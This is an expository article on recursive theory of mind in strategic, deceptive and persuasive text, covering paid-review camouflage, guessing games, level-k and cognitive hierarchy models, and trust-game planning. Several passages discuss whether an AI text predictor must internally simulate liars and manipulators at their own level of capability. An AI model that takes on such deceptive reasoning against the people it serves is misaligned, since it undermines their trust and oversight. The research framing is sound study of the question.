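# Recursive theory of mind in explaining strategic, deceptive and persuasive text

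## What it means to explain a text by its author's beliefs about the reader

Theory of mind is the practice of attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others to explain or predict what they do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because attributing one yields predictions about behaviour.

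People use theory of mind when they read and write. A reader who sees a glowing product review wonders who wrote it and why, and an author who expects that question writes differently. To explain what that author writes, we have to describe an agent (something whose behaviour can be explained by its beliefs, goals and choices) that has beliefs about another agent. A model with this structure is recursive. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have built recursive models of bargaining, lying, persuasion and competitive games, and a recurring question in their work is whether a simpler model would do as well. The question also matters for AI safety. A system that learns to predict what people write will encounter text by liars and manipulators, and if predicting them requires running something like them, the system contains the kind of agent its builders wanted to keep out.

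### Minds inside minds

Researchers count the levels of nesting in orders. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) describes zero-order reasoning as concerning facts about the world, and each higher order models reasoning of the order below. *ToMATO* (2025), a test of theory of mind in language models, applies the same count to intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs.

A review of a kettle can illustrate the orders of theory of mind. "The kettle works" is order zero. "The reviewer wants the kettle to sell" is first order. "The reader believes that the reviewer wants the kettle to sell" is second order, and is a fair description of ordinary suspicion. One more layer gives "the reviewer believes that the reader believes that the reviewer wants the kettle to sell", which describes a promoter who anticipates that suspicion. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four such steps make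 people uncomfortable.

Economists often count steps of strategic reply instead, as in level-k models, where each player best-responds to players one level below. In AI, an agent in an interactive POMDP plans while estimating a hidden state that includes models of the other agents.

A sentence that nests four people's beliefs does not always require fourth-order reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake move and knew the others were watching, that one event gives the answer, and there is no need to track each person's beliefs separately. In Hi-ToM, an existing test for language models, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions required a separate event for each layer. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories answered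 41.7% of fourth-order questions correctly when the story allowed a lower-order shortcut, and 6.7% when it did not.

### A review that admits a flaw

An author's intention is a latent variable, which nobody observes but a reader infers because it helps to explain the text. Bayesian explanation makes this inference by multiplying the probability of each explanation before the evidence arrived (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if that explanation held, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

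*AutoToM* (2025), a system that answers questions about people's mental states, applies this method under the name Bayesian inverse planning. It assumes that a person acts rationally on certain beliefs and goals, predicts the actions that would follow, and then reasons backwards from the person's actions to their beliefs and goals. Such a model needs only the mental states that make a difference. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) notes in passing that if a person can see everything relevant, the model doesn't need a separate variable for their beliefs, because those beliefs will always match the facts.

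In an example with invented numbers, half of the reviewers on a website are honest and half are paid promoters. One review praises a kettle and admits that its cord is short. Honest reviewers admit a flaw half the time. Simple promoters, who believe only that praise sells, do so 5% of the time. Promoters who expect suspicious readers do so half the time, to pass for honest.

Suppose that every promoter is simple, and that 500 of 1,000 honest reviews admit a flaw while 50 of 1,000 paid reviews do. The posterior probability that a review admitting a flaw is honest is then 500/550, or 0.91. Now suppose that half of the promoters anticipate suspicion. The 500 simple promoters write 25 reviews that admit a flaw and the 500 anticipating ones write 250, for a total of 275. The posterior drops to 500/775, or 0.65.

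The reader presumably cares more about the kettle than about the reviewer. Suppose the kettle works with probability 0.9 if the review is honest and 0.3 if it is paid. The overall probability that it works is then 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.85 when all promoters are simple, and 0.69 when some are anticipating promoters.

| | Every promoter is simple | Half anticipate suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid reviews that admit a flaw | 5% | 27.5% |
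| Chance that a review admitting a flaw is honest | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Chance that the kettle works, given such a review | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Chance that a review with no flaw is honest | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Pure praise becomes slightly more credible in the second column because some promoters have stopped writing it. If every promoter anticipated suspicion, the reader would learn nothing from the mention of the short cord. The chance that the reviewer is honest would stay at 0.5 and the chance that the kettle works at 0.6.

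### What the simpler account gets wrong

If anticipating promoters exist, the account on which all promoters are simple underestimates how often paid reviews admit flaws. It predicts 5%, but the true figure is 27.5%, which anyone with a batch of confirmed paid reviews could check by counting. The account also leads a reader to expect that 85% of kettles whose reviews praise them and admit a flaw will work, when only 69% do. Buying a sample of these kettles would reveal the gap even if nobody knew which reviewers were paid.

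Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, measures both a theory's complexity and the data it accounts for in bits, and sees reason to believe the theory only if the data outweigh the complexity. With the kettle numbers, each confirmed paid review adds an average of about 0.39 bits of support for the richer account, which includes the anticipating promoter. If that type of promoter takes 20 bits to specify, about 51 such reviews would justify including it.

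A simpler account, however, leaves out the promoter's beliefs about the reader and assumes only that promoters admit flaws 27.5% of the time. With that single number, it gives the same posteriors as the recursive account, so it beats the 5% account by the same margin. The recursive account's advantage over the 5% account is therefore little evidence for recursion. Almost any recursive model that fits a body of text will have simpler competitors like this one, and its fit is not evidence for recursion until someone has tested them.

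The two accounts make different predictions when readers' beliefs change. If the promoters moved to a new site whose readers had never heard of paid reviews, those who admit flaws to disarm suspicion would have no reason to do so. The recursive account therefore predicts a fall towards 5%, while the flat-rate account, as it stands, still predicts 27.5%.

### Writing such a text and explaining it

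A promoter who thinks "readers believe I want to sell this" has a second-order thought. Explaining that promoter takes a third-order thought, one order above the thinking that produced the text. But a promoter can also write the line about the short cord without thinking about minds at all, by following an employer's template or by trial and error.

A seller could discover by trial and error that mentioning a minor drawback can make a product more appealing, and use the effect without knowing why it works. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, showed 141 people a description of hiking boots that was either all praise or praise with one drawback, that the boots came in only two colours. Half of the participants had to count their glances away from the screen, which left them less attention for the text. On a seven-point scale, the drawback raised these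 distracted readers' interest in buying from 3.29 to 4.26, but lowered attentive readers' interest from 4.24 to 3.36. Ein-Gar and colleagues explain the rise without assuming that readers infer anything about the seller's honesty. They propose that a minor drawback sends a distracted reader back to a good first impression, which then looks better still. The participants knew that they were reading marketing, so the experiment cannot show how much suspicion adds to the effect when readers wonder whether the author is honest.

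Some real promoters do reason about suspicion. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) surveyed 38 brokers of paid Amazon reviews and 36 buyers who write such reviews in exchange for a refund. The paid reviews had to give five stars, so buyers tried to make their profiles look genuine through their other reviews. Thirteen brokers recommended writing some one- and two-star reviews of other products, and eleven buyers reported the tactic. One buyer expected Amazon to see through very low ratings ("they will think I am doing it to balance out") and so wrote three- and four-star reviews, which offer a cheat no obvious benefit. This is at least second-order reasoning.

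The other ten or so may simply have followed the brokers' advice. An observer would have trouble telling someone who works out the camouflage from someone who copies it. *Chimpanzee minds* makes a related point, that humans and chimpanzees may share a very similar set of social behaviours, with humans adding a second way of coding them, in terms of mental states.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considered how to tell whether an animal wants to change what its companions believe or only what they do. Suppose an animal calls and its companions hide under a bush. The caller may want them to believe that a predator is near, or it may only want them under the bush. If hiding is all that ever happens, mentioning belief adds nothing to the explanation. But if the companions run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their situation, and each response suits the same information,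 then "it wants them to act as if a predator were near" is a simpler description than a list of the responses. Bennett noted that "it wants them not to be eaten" also covers the list, and concluded that the information must have several unrelated uses before we can credit the caller with a thought about its companions' thoughts.

Bennett also gave less weight to the familiar rule of always preferring the lower explanation. When two hypotheses predict different behaviour, researchers should look for behaviour that fits only one of them. Simplicity is a reason to choose between hypotheses only when they predict exactly the same things.

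Oak and Shafiq's list of tactics passes a rough version of Bennett's test. Buyers search by keyword instead of following a link, browse similar products, wait ten days or more before posting, and attach photographs. These acts have no physical feature in common, but each would lead Amazon to believe that the buyer is an ordinary customer. This is good evidence that whoever drew up the list was thinking about what Amazon would believe, but only weak evidence that the people who received it were.

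It is also a little odd to speak of what Amazon believes, because one broker described the detector as two computer programs, one for content and one for timing and search behaviour. This hardly matters on the view in Daniel Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), which counts any system that people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it as an intentional system, however it works inside.

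### Three versions of the claim

The claim that strategic text requires recursion may mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one.

Version (a) is the claim that the best compact explanation of such text contains nested agents. It gains support whenever a nested model predicts better than the best non-nested model by more than the penalty for its extra complexity, especially when readers' beliefs have shifted. It loses support when a constant rate or a copied rule predicts equally well, or when adding another order of recursion doesn't change the predictions.

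Even within one task, the benefit of modelling nested beliefs can vary from one order to the next. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a virtual learner to which people taught a card-sorting rule. A first-order learner, which modelled the teacher's belief about the rule, would have behaved exactly like a learner with no theory of mind, because the teacher always knows the rule. A second-order learner, which tracked what the teacher thought the learner knew, could point out when the teacher was wrong about this, and the 30 people in the study chose more informative cards when they taught it.

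Version (b) is a claim about mechanism, that any accurate predictor must compute something equivalent to those nested agents. The claim depends on what "accurate" means. Worden imagines a multiplication program that looks up answers in a huge table of stored facts. It passes every test the table covers, but that gives no reason to trust it on problems outside the table. A predictor of reviews could rely on stored wording in the same way. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how researchers have tested for this by altering familiar puzzles. In one classic puzzle, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label forms a false belief about what is inside. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn and the false belief disappears. In 2023 GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, often passed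 the original and failed the altered version. These failures don't clearly show reliance on stored wording, since later work traced many such errors to a poor grasp of what transparency implies.

A proof would support (b). So would evidence that predictors that stay accurate in unfamiliar situations contain variables tracking what an author believes about the reader, and that altering those variables changes the prediction. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has proposed that language models represent the agents behind a text in roughly this way. A predictor that stayed accurate in unfamiliar situations without such variables would refute (b).

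The closest formal result is in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves that goal-directed agents must learn a predictive model of their environment to reach a certain degree of flexibility. The theorem is far from establishing (b), because a text predictor need not pursue goals and a model of an environment need not represent minds within minds. The paper also argues that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the disorder of its environment acts deterministically. People often cite that theorem here for the claim that any successful controller of a system must be a model of it.

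Version (c), the one that worries people who work on AI safety, is that the predictor must do all this by running reasoning as capable as the author's own. The natural argument for it is that a negotiator's next sentence may come from long thought, and nobody can predict it without working it out too. Experiments would favour (c) if predictors got better at predicting skilled authors only as fast as they acquired the skill themselves.

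Much of the existing work predicts other agents with less computation. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, uses the term recursive reasoning only for methods that represent nested beliefs and "simulate" how other agents think, and the other methods it covers do without nested beliefs. Callaghan and colleagues kept the nested beliefs but skipped the simulation, using an interactive POMDP to update second-order beliefs without solving the planning problem, which is the part that takes the most computation. In a method by You and colleagues, a language model reads each story once and records who learned what, and who knew that they had learned it. A plain program then answers the nested questions by looking up the right record. This method scored 76.6% on questions where the best rival prompting method scored 55.3%. The questions test only what each character believes,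 not what a clever character would write next, which is where (c) is strongest.

The kettle example shows where the disagreement lies. A reader can compute 0.65 by hand without being able to write a persuasive review, but the calculation relies on an estimate that anticipating promoters admit a flaw half the time. That estimate can come from counting past cases, unless no promoter has tried the trick yet. To predict a new trick, a predictor may have to work it out as the promoter would.

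## The number-guessing game: how many steps of reasoning people take

The kettle example used an invented number for the share of promoters who anticipate suspicion. Economists have measured something similar with a game in which each player's answer is a clue to how far that player has thought about the others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call it the beauty contest because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces the other readers will find prettiest.

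### Why the equilibrium is zero

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target, two thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7, and a guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7. Once every player sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and below 1 in the twelfth round. Zero is the only number that is never ruled out.

Each round of reasoning requires another layer of belief about the other players. A player only needs to understand the rules to avoid numbers above 66.7. Avoiding numbers above 44.4 also requires believing that the others understand the rules, and avoiding numbers above 29.6 requires believing that the others believe this too.

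Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. If somebody sometimes chose a positive number in an equilibrium, two thirds of the average would be below the highest number chosen, so whoever chose that number would have a better chance of winning with a smaller one. When players have to pick whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium as well. This is the case in the *New York Times* version, which had more than 61,000 players and which opens the talk *Modeling Human Play in Games* (Leyton-Brown, 2016).

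### What people guessed

Nagel ran ten sessions with 166 people in all. In each session, 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). The multiplier was 2/3 in four sessions, 1/2 in three and 4/3 in three.

In the first round of the sessions with a multiplier of one half or two thirds, nobody chose zero and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average guess was 27.1 when the multiplier was one half and 36.7 when it was two thirds. Nagel proposed that players start from 50, the average of random guesses, and apply the multiplier a few times. With two thirds, this gives 33.3, then 22.2, then 14.8. Almost half of the guesses were close to the one-step or two-step number, and few fell between them. Only 6% to 10% of players took three or more steps.

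Guesses changed with the multiplier, which would not have happened if people had been picking favourite numbers. The different multipliers also helped to test whether people started from 100 and eliminated numbers from the top. With a multiplier of one half, starting from 100 gives the same series as starting from 50 (50, 25, 12.5), one step behind, so the guesses cannot show which starting point people used. With two thirds the series differ, and Nagel concluded that most players had not started from 100.

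A guess of zero would have lost. In the two-thirds sessions the best guess, given everyone else's guesses, was about 25, and around a quarter of the players were close to it. Someone who had reasoned all the way to zero but expected the others to stop early would also have done well to guess about 25. So a guess depends both on how far a player can reason and on how far the player thinks the others will.

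Guesses fell in later rounds, with the median in one session going from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. But when Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two. Players who had aimed too high in one round tended to aim for a smaller fraction of the previous average in the next, and players who had aimed too low tended to aim for a larger one. Leaving out the winners, between 67% and 78% of the changes in each session fitted this rule, which players can follow without considering what the others are thinking. There is more for models that combine nested beliefs with learning over many rounds, such as the interactive POMDP, to explain in games where players can influence each other, which is hard to do in a group of 16.

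### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k is a general version of Nagel's steps, which economists have also applied to games in which players can lie. Level 0 follows a simple rule, usually a random choice, and each level above it best-responds to the one below. In the guessing game,

x₀ = 50 and xₖ = (2/3) × xₖ₋₁, so xₖ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

This ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. With 16 players, the best reply when the others' guesses average 50 is 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone calculated this.

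A player's level is one higher than the order of theory of mind it requires. A level-1 player assumes that the others guess at random, which takes no theory of mind. A level-2 player thinks that the others expect an average of 50, which is a first-order thought, and a level-3 player has a second-order thought. A guess of 33 can therefore come from someone who has no view about anybody's beliefs, and recursive theory of mind becomes part of the explanation only at 22, the level-2 guess.

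Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, objected that the beliefs in level-k get worse as players get cleverer. A level-6 player who thinks that everyone else is at level 5 is wrong about nearly everyone. In their cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player knows the relative numbers of players at each lower level, but is overconfident and thinks that nobody else has reached level k. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, then a level-k player believes that the share is

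gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h below k, and zero for h equal to k or above.

The player then chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff against that mixture. For the true shares, Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!,

in which τ is the average number of steps. They derive it from the assumption that f(k)/f(k−1) is proportional to 1/k, so that each further step becomes harder to take, as it would if working memory were the limit.

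With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player therefore thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
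| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Level-k guesses keep falling towards zero as k rises. Cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3, two thirds of the true average of 33.5, because a very sophisticated player has almost correct beliefs about the other players.

Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to the average guess in Nagel's two-thirds sessions and got τ = 1.1. The fitted model nearly matched the spread of guesses, with a standard deviation of 19.4 against 20.0 in the data, but it matched the clusters less well. Its most common guess was 34, compared with 25 in the data. Its level-2 players guess about 27, in the gap where Nagel found few guesses, whereas level-k predicts that they guess 22.2, in the middle of a cluster.

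The case for the cognitive hierarchy comes more from other games. In one, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all the entrants and nothing if there is not, while players who stay out always earn 0.5. People get close to the right number of entrants on the first try without communicating, which Daniel Kahneman wrote looked like magic. Level-k predicts a single jump in entry when there is room for half of the players, because each level does the opposite of the level below it. In the cognitive hierarchy, level-2 players enter when they expect too few level-0 and level-1 players to enter and stay out when they expect too many, so total entry rises much more smoothly with the market's capacity.

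### How stable the estimates are

Across 24 sets of data from guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps people take, and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person in one version of the game roughly doubled the estimate. Another 60 estimates from other kinds of game had a median of 1.55, and the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21.

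These numbers are regular enough for rough predictions, but they are not clean measurements of how people think about each other. In the two-player guessing game, zero is the best choice whatever the other player does, because two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that everyone who takes even one step of reasoning will choose zero, but two dozen students at Pasadena City College guessed 54.2 on average. Misjudging their opponent's reasoning can't explain this, because the best choice didn't depend on it, so they must have missed something about the game. Some of the high guesses in larger groups presumably have the same cause.

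The model also fails in three of the matrix games that Camerer and colleagues tested. Many players in these games chose the equilibrium action, even though no number of reasoning steps leads to it from random play. The best-fitting τ was zero, which means the model treated every player as choosing at random.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether a person's level is stable across games. They estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation, so knowing who reasoned further in one family did not help predict who would in the other. This is a serious problem for using a person's level in one game to predict what they will do or write elsewhere. It is less of a problem for predicting a crowd, since the average can be steady while individuals' levels change.

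*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) raises the same issue for artificial players. It distinguishes a static level, which a player chooses once and keeps, from a dynamic level, which can change between rounds, and predicts that regularities in human play come from dynamic levels. Its language-model agents kept the same level throughout a repeated game. They cooperated differently when a game had a fixed end than when it could go on indefinitely, but telling them which round was the last did not make them defect, even though reasoning backwards from the end would favour defecting.

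### A game with no arithmetic

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) removes two weaknesses of the guessing game, the multiplication and the doubt about where players start. Each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who isn't thinking about the other player would make the obvious request, 20. One step of reasoning gives 19, two steps give 18 and three give 17. It barely matters whether level 0 asks for 20 or picks at random, since the best reply is 19 either way.

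Everyone making the same request can't be an equilibrium, because a player could always earn more by switching to a different one. In equilibrium, players randomize, and half of all requests are for 15 or 16. Arad and Rubinstein's students rarely asked for these. They most often asked for 17 or 18, with about three in ten choosing each.

In the level-k model, the students who asked for 17 are at level 3. They make up a much larger share than the 6% to 10% who reached level 3 in Nagel's classrooms, probably because subtracting one is easier than multiplying by two thirds. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, players at levels 2, 3 and 4 all ask for 18 because they still expect many requests for 19, and only those at level 5 or above ask for 17. The model predicts that about 4% of requests will be for 17. As in the guessing game, the clusters look more like what level-k predicts.

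The cognitive hierarchy can still make predictions for games without data. *General Social Agents* (2025) used it as a benchmark for 1,500 games that no human had yet played, including variations on the money request game. It took τ from earlier literature and calculated each prediction from the game's rules alone. Modest changes in a game's wording led to very different predictions.

### Reasons that players wrote down

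A guess of 22 fits a level-2 player, but it also fits someone who multiplied 50 by two thirds twice because that seemed right. Players' written reasons can distinguish the two. Nagel gave each player a sheet for comments and reported that the comments seemed to support the model. Comments from later rounds contained fewer calculations, and most players wrote only that the average would go down.

Players had nothing to gain from explaining themselves well on those sheets. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of Your Mind*, gave players a reason to. People played the guessing game in teams of two, and each sent the other a proposed number and an argument for it before both made a final choice. Since the team-mate's choice might be the one that counted, each player had an incentive to argue clearly. The researchers then classified the reasoning in the messages by level. The text is direct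 evidence of that reasoning, since a message arguing that most people will say 33, so the team should say 22, states a belief that a guess of 22 would only suggest.

Having to explain may also change how people think. Camerer and colleagues noted that players who must state what they expect others to do sometimes take more steps of reasoning. The messages may therefore overstate how much people reason about each other unprompted.

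### Noise instead of levels

Quantal response is another way to explain why people miss the equilibrium. Players choose better options more often but not always, and their mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. The usual formula gives action a the probability

exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(a′)),

where u is the expected payoff, the sum runs over all the available actions, and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. If one of two options is worth 2 points more than the other, a player with λ = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time.

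In a quantal response equilibrium, all players make noisy choices and have correct expectations about how noisy the others are. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 respond perfectly to mistaken beliefs. Quantal response equilibrium is therefore an alternative to the idea that people take a small number of steps of reasoning, but it still assumes that they think about each other. Many researchers combine the two models by giving the players at each level noisy choices.

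### Neural networks without levels

Machine learning posed a bigger challenge to recursion. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict which row a person would choose in a one-shot game from the payoff table alone. The main part of the network contained no theory of how people reason, though optional extra layers modeled each player responding to the other's predicted choices. The network clearly outperformed the best earlier model, which combined iterated reasoning, noisy responses and features designed by experts.

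D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the main part of such a network can reason strategically without the extra layers. They wrote down weights that make it find the action that could give the opponent its highest payoff and then respond to that action. A trained network may not learn to do this, but because it could, success without explicit levels is not evidence that recursion is absent.

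D'Eon and colleagues therefore built a network that provably cannot reason this way. It first combines each outcome's two payoffs into one number, such as their sum. Predicting the opponent's move requires the opponent's payoffs, and responding to that prediction requires one's own, but no later part of the network has both. The network can still learn that people like high payoffs for themselves, fair outcomes or a large total.

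They compared the networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 earlier studies, repeating the training 250 times with different splits of the data. On its own, the restricted network did worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy responses, random level-0 players and only two adjustable parameters. When they added a single level of players who respond to the restricted network's predictions, it matched the Hartford network. The Hartford network on its own only matched a recursive model with five parameters, but it also improved substantially when it had explicit layers for iterated reasoning.

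This is the best evidence in the guessing-game literature for version (a), the claim that the best compact explanation contains nested agents, but it supports only a little nesting. Adding a second or third level to the restricted network made its predictions considerably worse, which D'Eon and colleagues suspect was overfitting. Players at the one useful level already need first-order theory of mind, because they respond to opponents who want things, such as a high payoff or a fair split, whereas a level-1 player in Nagel's game responds to random numbers.

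### Ninety thousand choices

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, with 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games. Each game had two players with two options each, and players didn't learn the result of one game before playing the next. The researchers trained a plain neural network to predict choices from each game's eight payoffs, then scored every other model by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing it achieved. The table combines scores from the published paper with some from the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues.

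| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, noisy | 82% |
| Level 2, noisy | 79% |
| Level 2, noisy, with a separate estimate of the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Level 3, same | 86.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, same | 86% |
| Level 2, with a network setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with a network setting everything for each game | 97% |
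| Plain network | 100% |

All of the models except those in the first and last rows also allow for players who dislike risk. Adding a second level of reasoning makes predictions slightly worse if players assume their opponents are as precise as they are, but improves them if players can think of their opponents as less precise. In the version that scored 96%, players' own precision averaged 9.28, and the precision they attributed to opponents averaged 1.09. People seem to expect others to reason about them, but not very precisely.

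Adding a third level of reasoning barely improves the model, and quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, does as well as a model with two or three. In games where each player has two options, these models often predict much the same choices, so even 93,460 choices are little help in working out how many steps people reason. The guessing game and the money request game measure this better because each level predicts a different number.

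Letting the noise depend on the game helped more than adding levels did. A level-1 model improved from 82% to 91% when a network set its noise game by game. Some of that gain may come from strategic reasoning, since the network receives the opponent's payoffs as input. But Zhu and colleagues also found that people tended to take longer to decide in games with noisier choices and, in a second experiment, to feel less sure of their answers. The correlations were modest, at 0.21 to 0.24. They fit the finding that a person's level changes from game to game, because how hard people find a game affects how many steps of reasoning they take.

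### What follows about depth and need

People playing a new game mostly take one or two steps of reasoning, or three when the steps are easy. This rarely goes beyond second-order theory of mind. The number of steps reflects how far people bother to reason, and how far they expect others to, more than the most they could manage.

Whether a predictor needs to contain nested agents depends on how much data it has been trained on. The plain network in Zhu and colleagues' study beat every recursive model on games outside its training data, including 500 from a second experiment. But all of these games came from the same generator, and the network had about 180,000 weights fitted to tens of thousands of human choices. It could not have made predictions for the money request game, which has ten options per player. A level-k model with random level-0 players can make predictions for that game from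 the rules alone. Neither fact settles version (b), the claim that any accurate predictor must compute something equivalent to nested agents. Nobody in these studies looked inside the trained networks for a representation of what one player expects of another.

The scores bear on version (c), in which predicting strategic people takes reasoning as capable as their own. Predicting these players took very little reasoning, just one or two noisy best responses to a table of eight numbers, but the players weren't doing much more than that themselves. A skilled negotiator might be harder to predict. The studies do show that playing well and predicting well are different abilities. The Nash equilibrium, which is what perfectly rational players would choose if they expected each other to be rational, scored 22% as a forecast of what people did, far below a simple model of players who make mistakes.

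## The repeated trust game: beliefs about beliefs as a planning model

Players in the guessing game have little reason to care what the others will think of them afterwards. Sellers, negotiators and liars usually do, because their actions now affect what the other side believes later. Economists study this with the multi-round trust game, in which two people exchange money for ten rounds without any other communication. Each round, one player, the investor, receives $20 and sends any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns any part of the tripled sum.

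In a single round, a trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. The same happens over ten rounds if both players reason backwards. A good reputation is useless after round ten, so the trustee has no reason to protect it in that round, and therefore none in round nine, and so on back to the start. Real players do much better. In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) report that most investors send more than half of their money and that trustees most often split the total evenly.

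Fairness explains some of this behavior, since many trustees still split the money evenly in round ten. But it doesn't explain why some trustees return more than a fair share early on and much less later, or why some investors cut their investments as the end approaches. These trustees seem to be building a reputation to exploit later, and these investors seem to expect that. To explain this, a model has to include the investor's belief about what kind of person the trustee is, and the trustee's belief about that belief.

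### One generous repayment

Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, simulated a game that shows how this works. Their trustees feel some guilt about coming out ahead, and a trustee's utility in a round is

own money − guilt × (the amount by which it exceeds the investor's money).

Each extra dollar the trustee keeps widens the payoff gap by two dollars, so it changes the trustee's utility by 1 − 2 × guilt. With no future rounds to consider, a trustee with guilt above 0.5 equalizes the payoffs and one with guilt below 0.5 keeps everything. The simulated investor assumes the trustee is either fair, with guilt of 0.7, or selfish, with guilt of 0.3, and initially considers the two equally likely.

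The investor sends $15, so the trustee, who is in fact selfish, has $45. An even split would mean returning $20, but the trustee returns $30, leaving itself with $15 and the investor with $35. If this were the only round, that would be a mistake, because returning nothing would give the trustee a utility of 45 − 0.3 × 40 = 33 instead of 15.

In exchange, the trustee gets a better reputation. The investor's belief that the trustee is fair rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, because the investor thinks a fair trustee is about three times as likely as a selfish one to return so much. A reader of kettle reviews makes the same inference from the mention of a short cord. The trustee can follow the inference too, so it expects the investor to think well of it. In round two the investor sends all $20, which becomes $60. Keeping all of that would be worth 42 to the trustee, for a total of 57 over two rounds.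 A trustee that kept everything in round one would have had 33, and the investor would have had little reason to send more.

The simulated trustee was less abrupt. It returned less in the following rounds, the investor stopped sending large amounts, and the trustee tried to win the investor back with more generous repayments in rounds five and seven. A trustee that returned $30 out of habit would look the same in round one but should behave differently in round ten, when a reputation is no longer useful.

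### A planner with its partner in the hidden state

Ray and colleagues' model is an interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the actions with the best expected rewards over time. The model represents anyone else in the environment only as noise.

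Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used a game with two doors to show the problem with treating other people as noise. One door hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. An agent can listen for the tiger's growl, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Opening a door is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure, so one growl isn't enough, but two growls from the same side raise its confidence to 97%. But if another player opened a door between the growls, the tiger may have moved, so the first growl no longer counts and the agent is only 85% sure. Opening a door then has an expected value of −6.5. An agent that treats the other player as noise can assume that the player opens doors at a fixed rate, but it cannot learn whether this particular player tends to open doors, or work out when that player will be sure enough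 to open one.

In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state therefore has two parts, the state of the physical world and a model of the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build these states up by level:

- At level 0, the agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and other agents are noise.
- At level 1, it has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent, including what that agent believes about the world.
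- At level l, it has beliefs about the physical world and about models of the other agent at every level below l.

A model of the other agent can be a simple rule, such as "chooses at random", or what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call an intentional model, which contains the other agent's beliefs and preferences, what it can do and observe, and the assumption that it chooses rationally. The agents cannot read or rewrite each other's models directly. They can change each other's beliefs only by doing something the other can observe.

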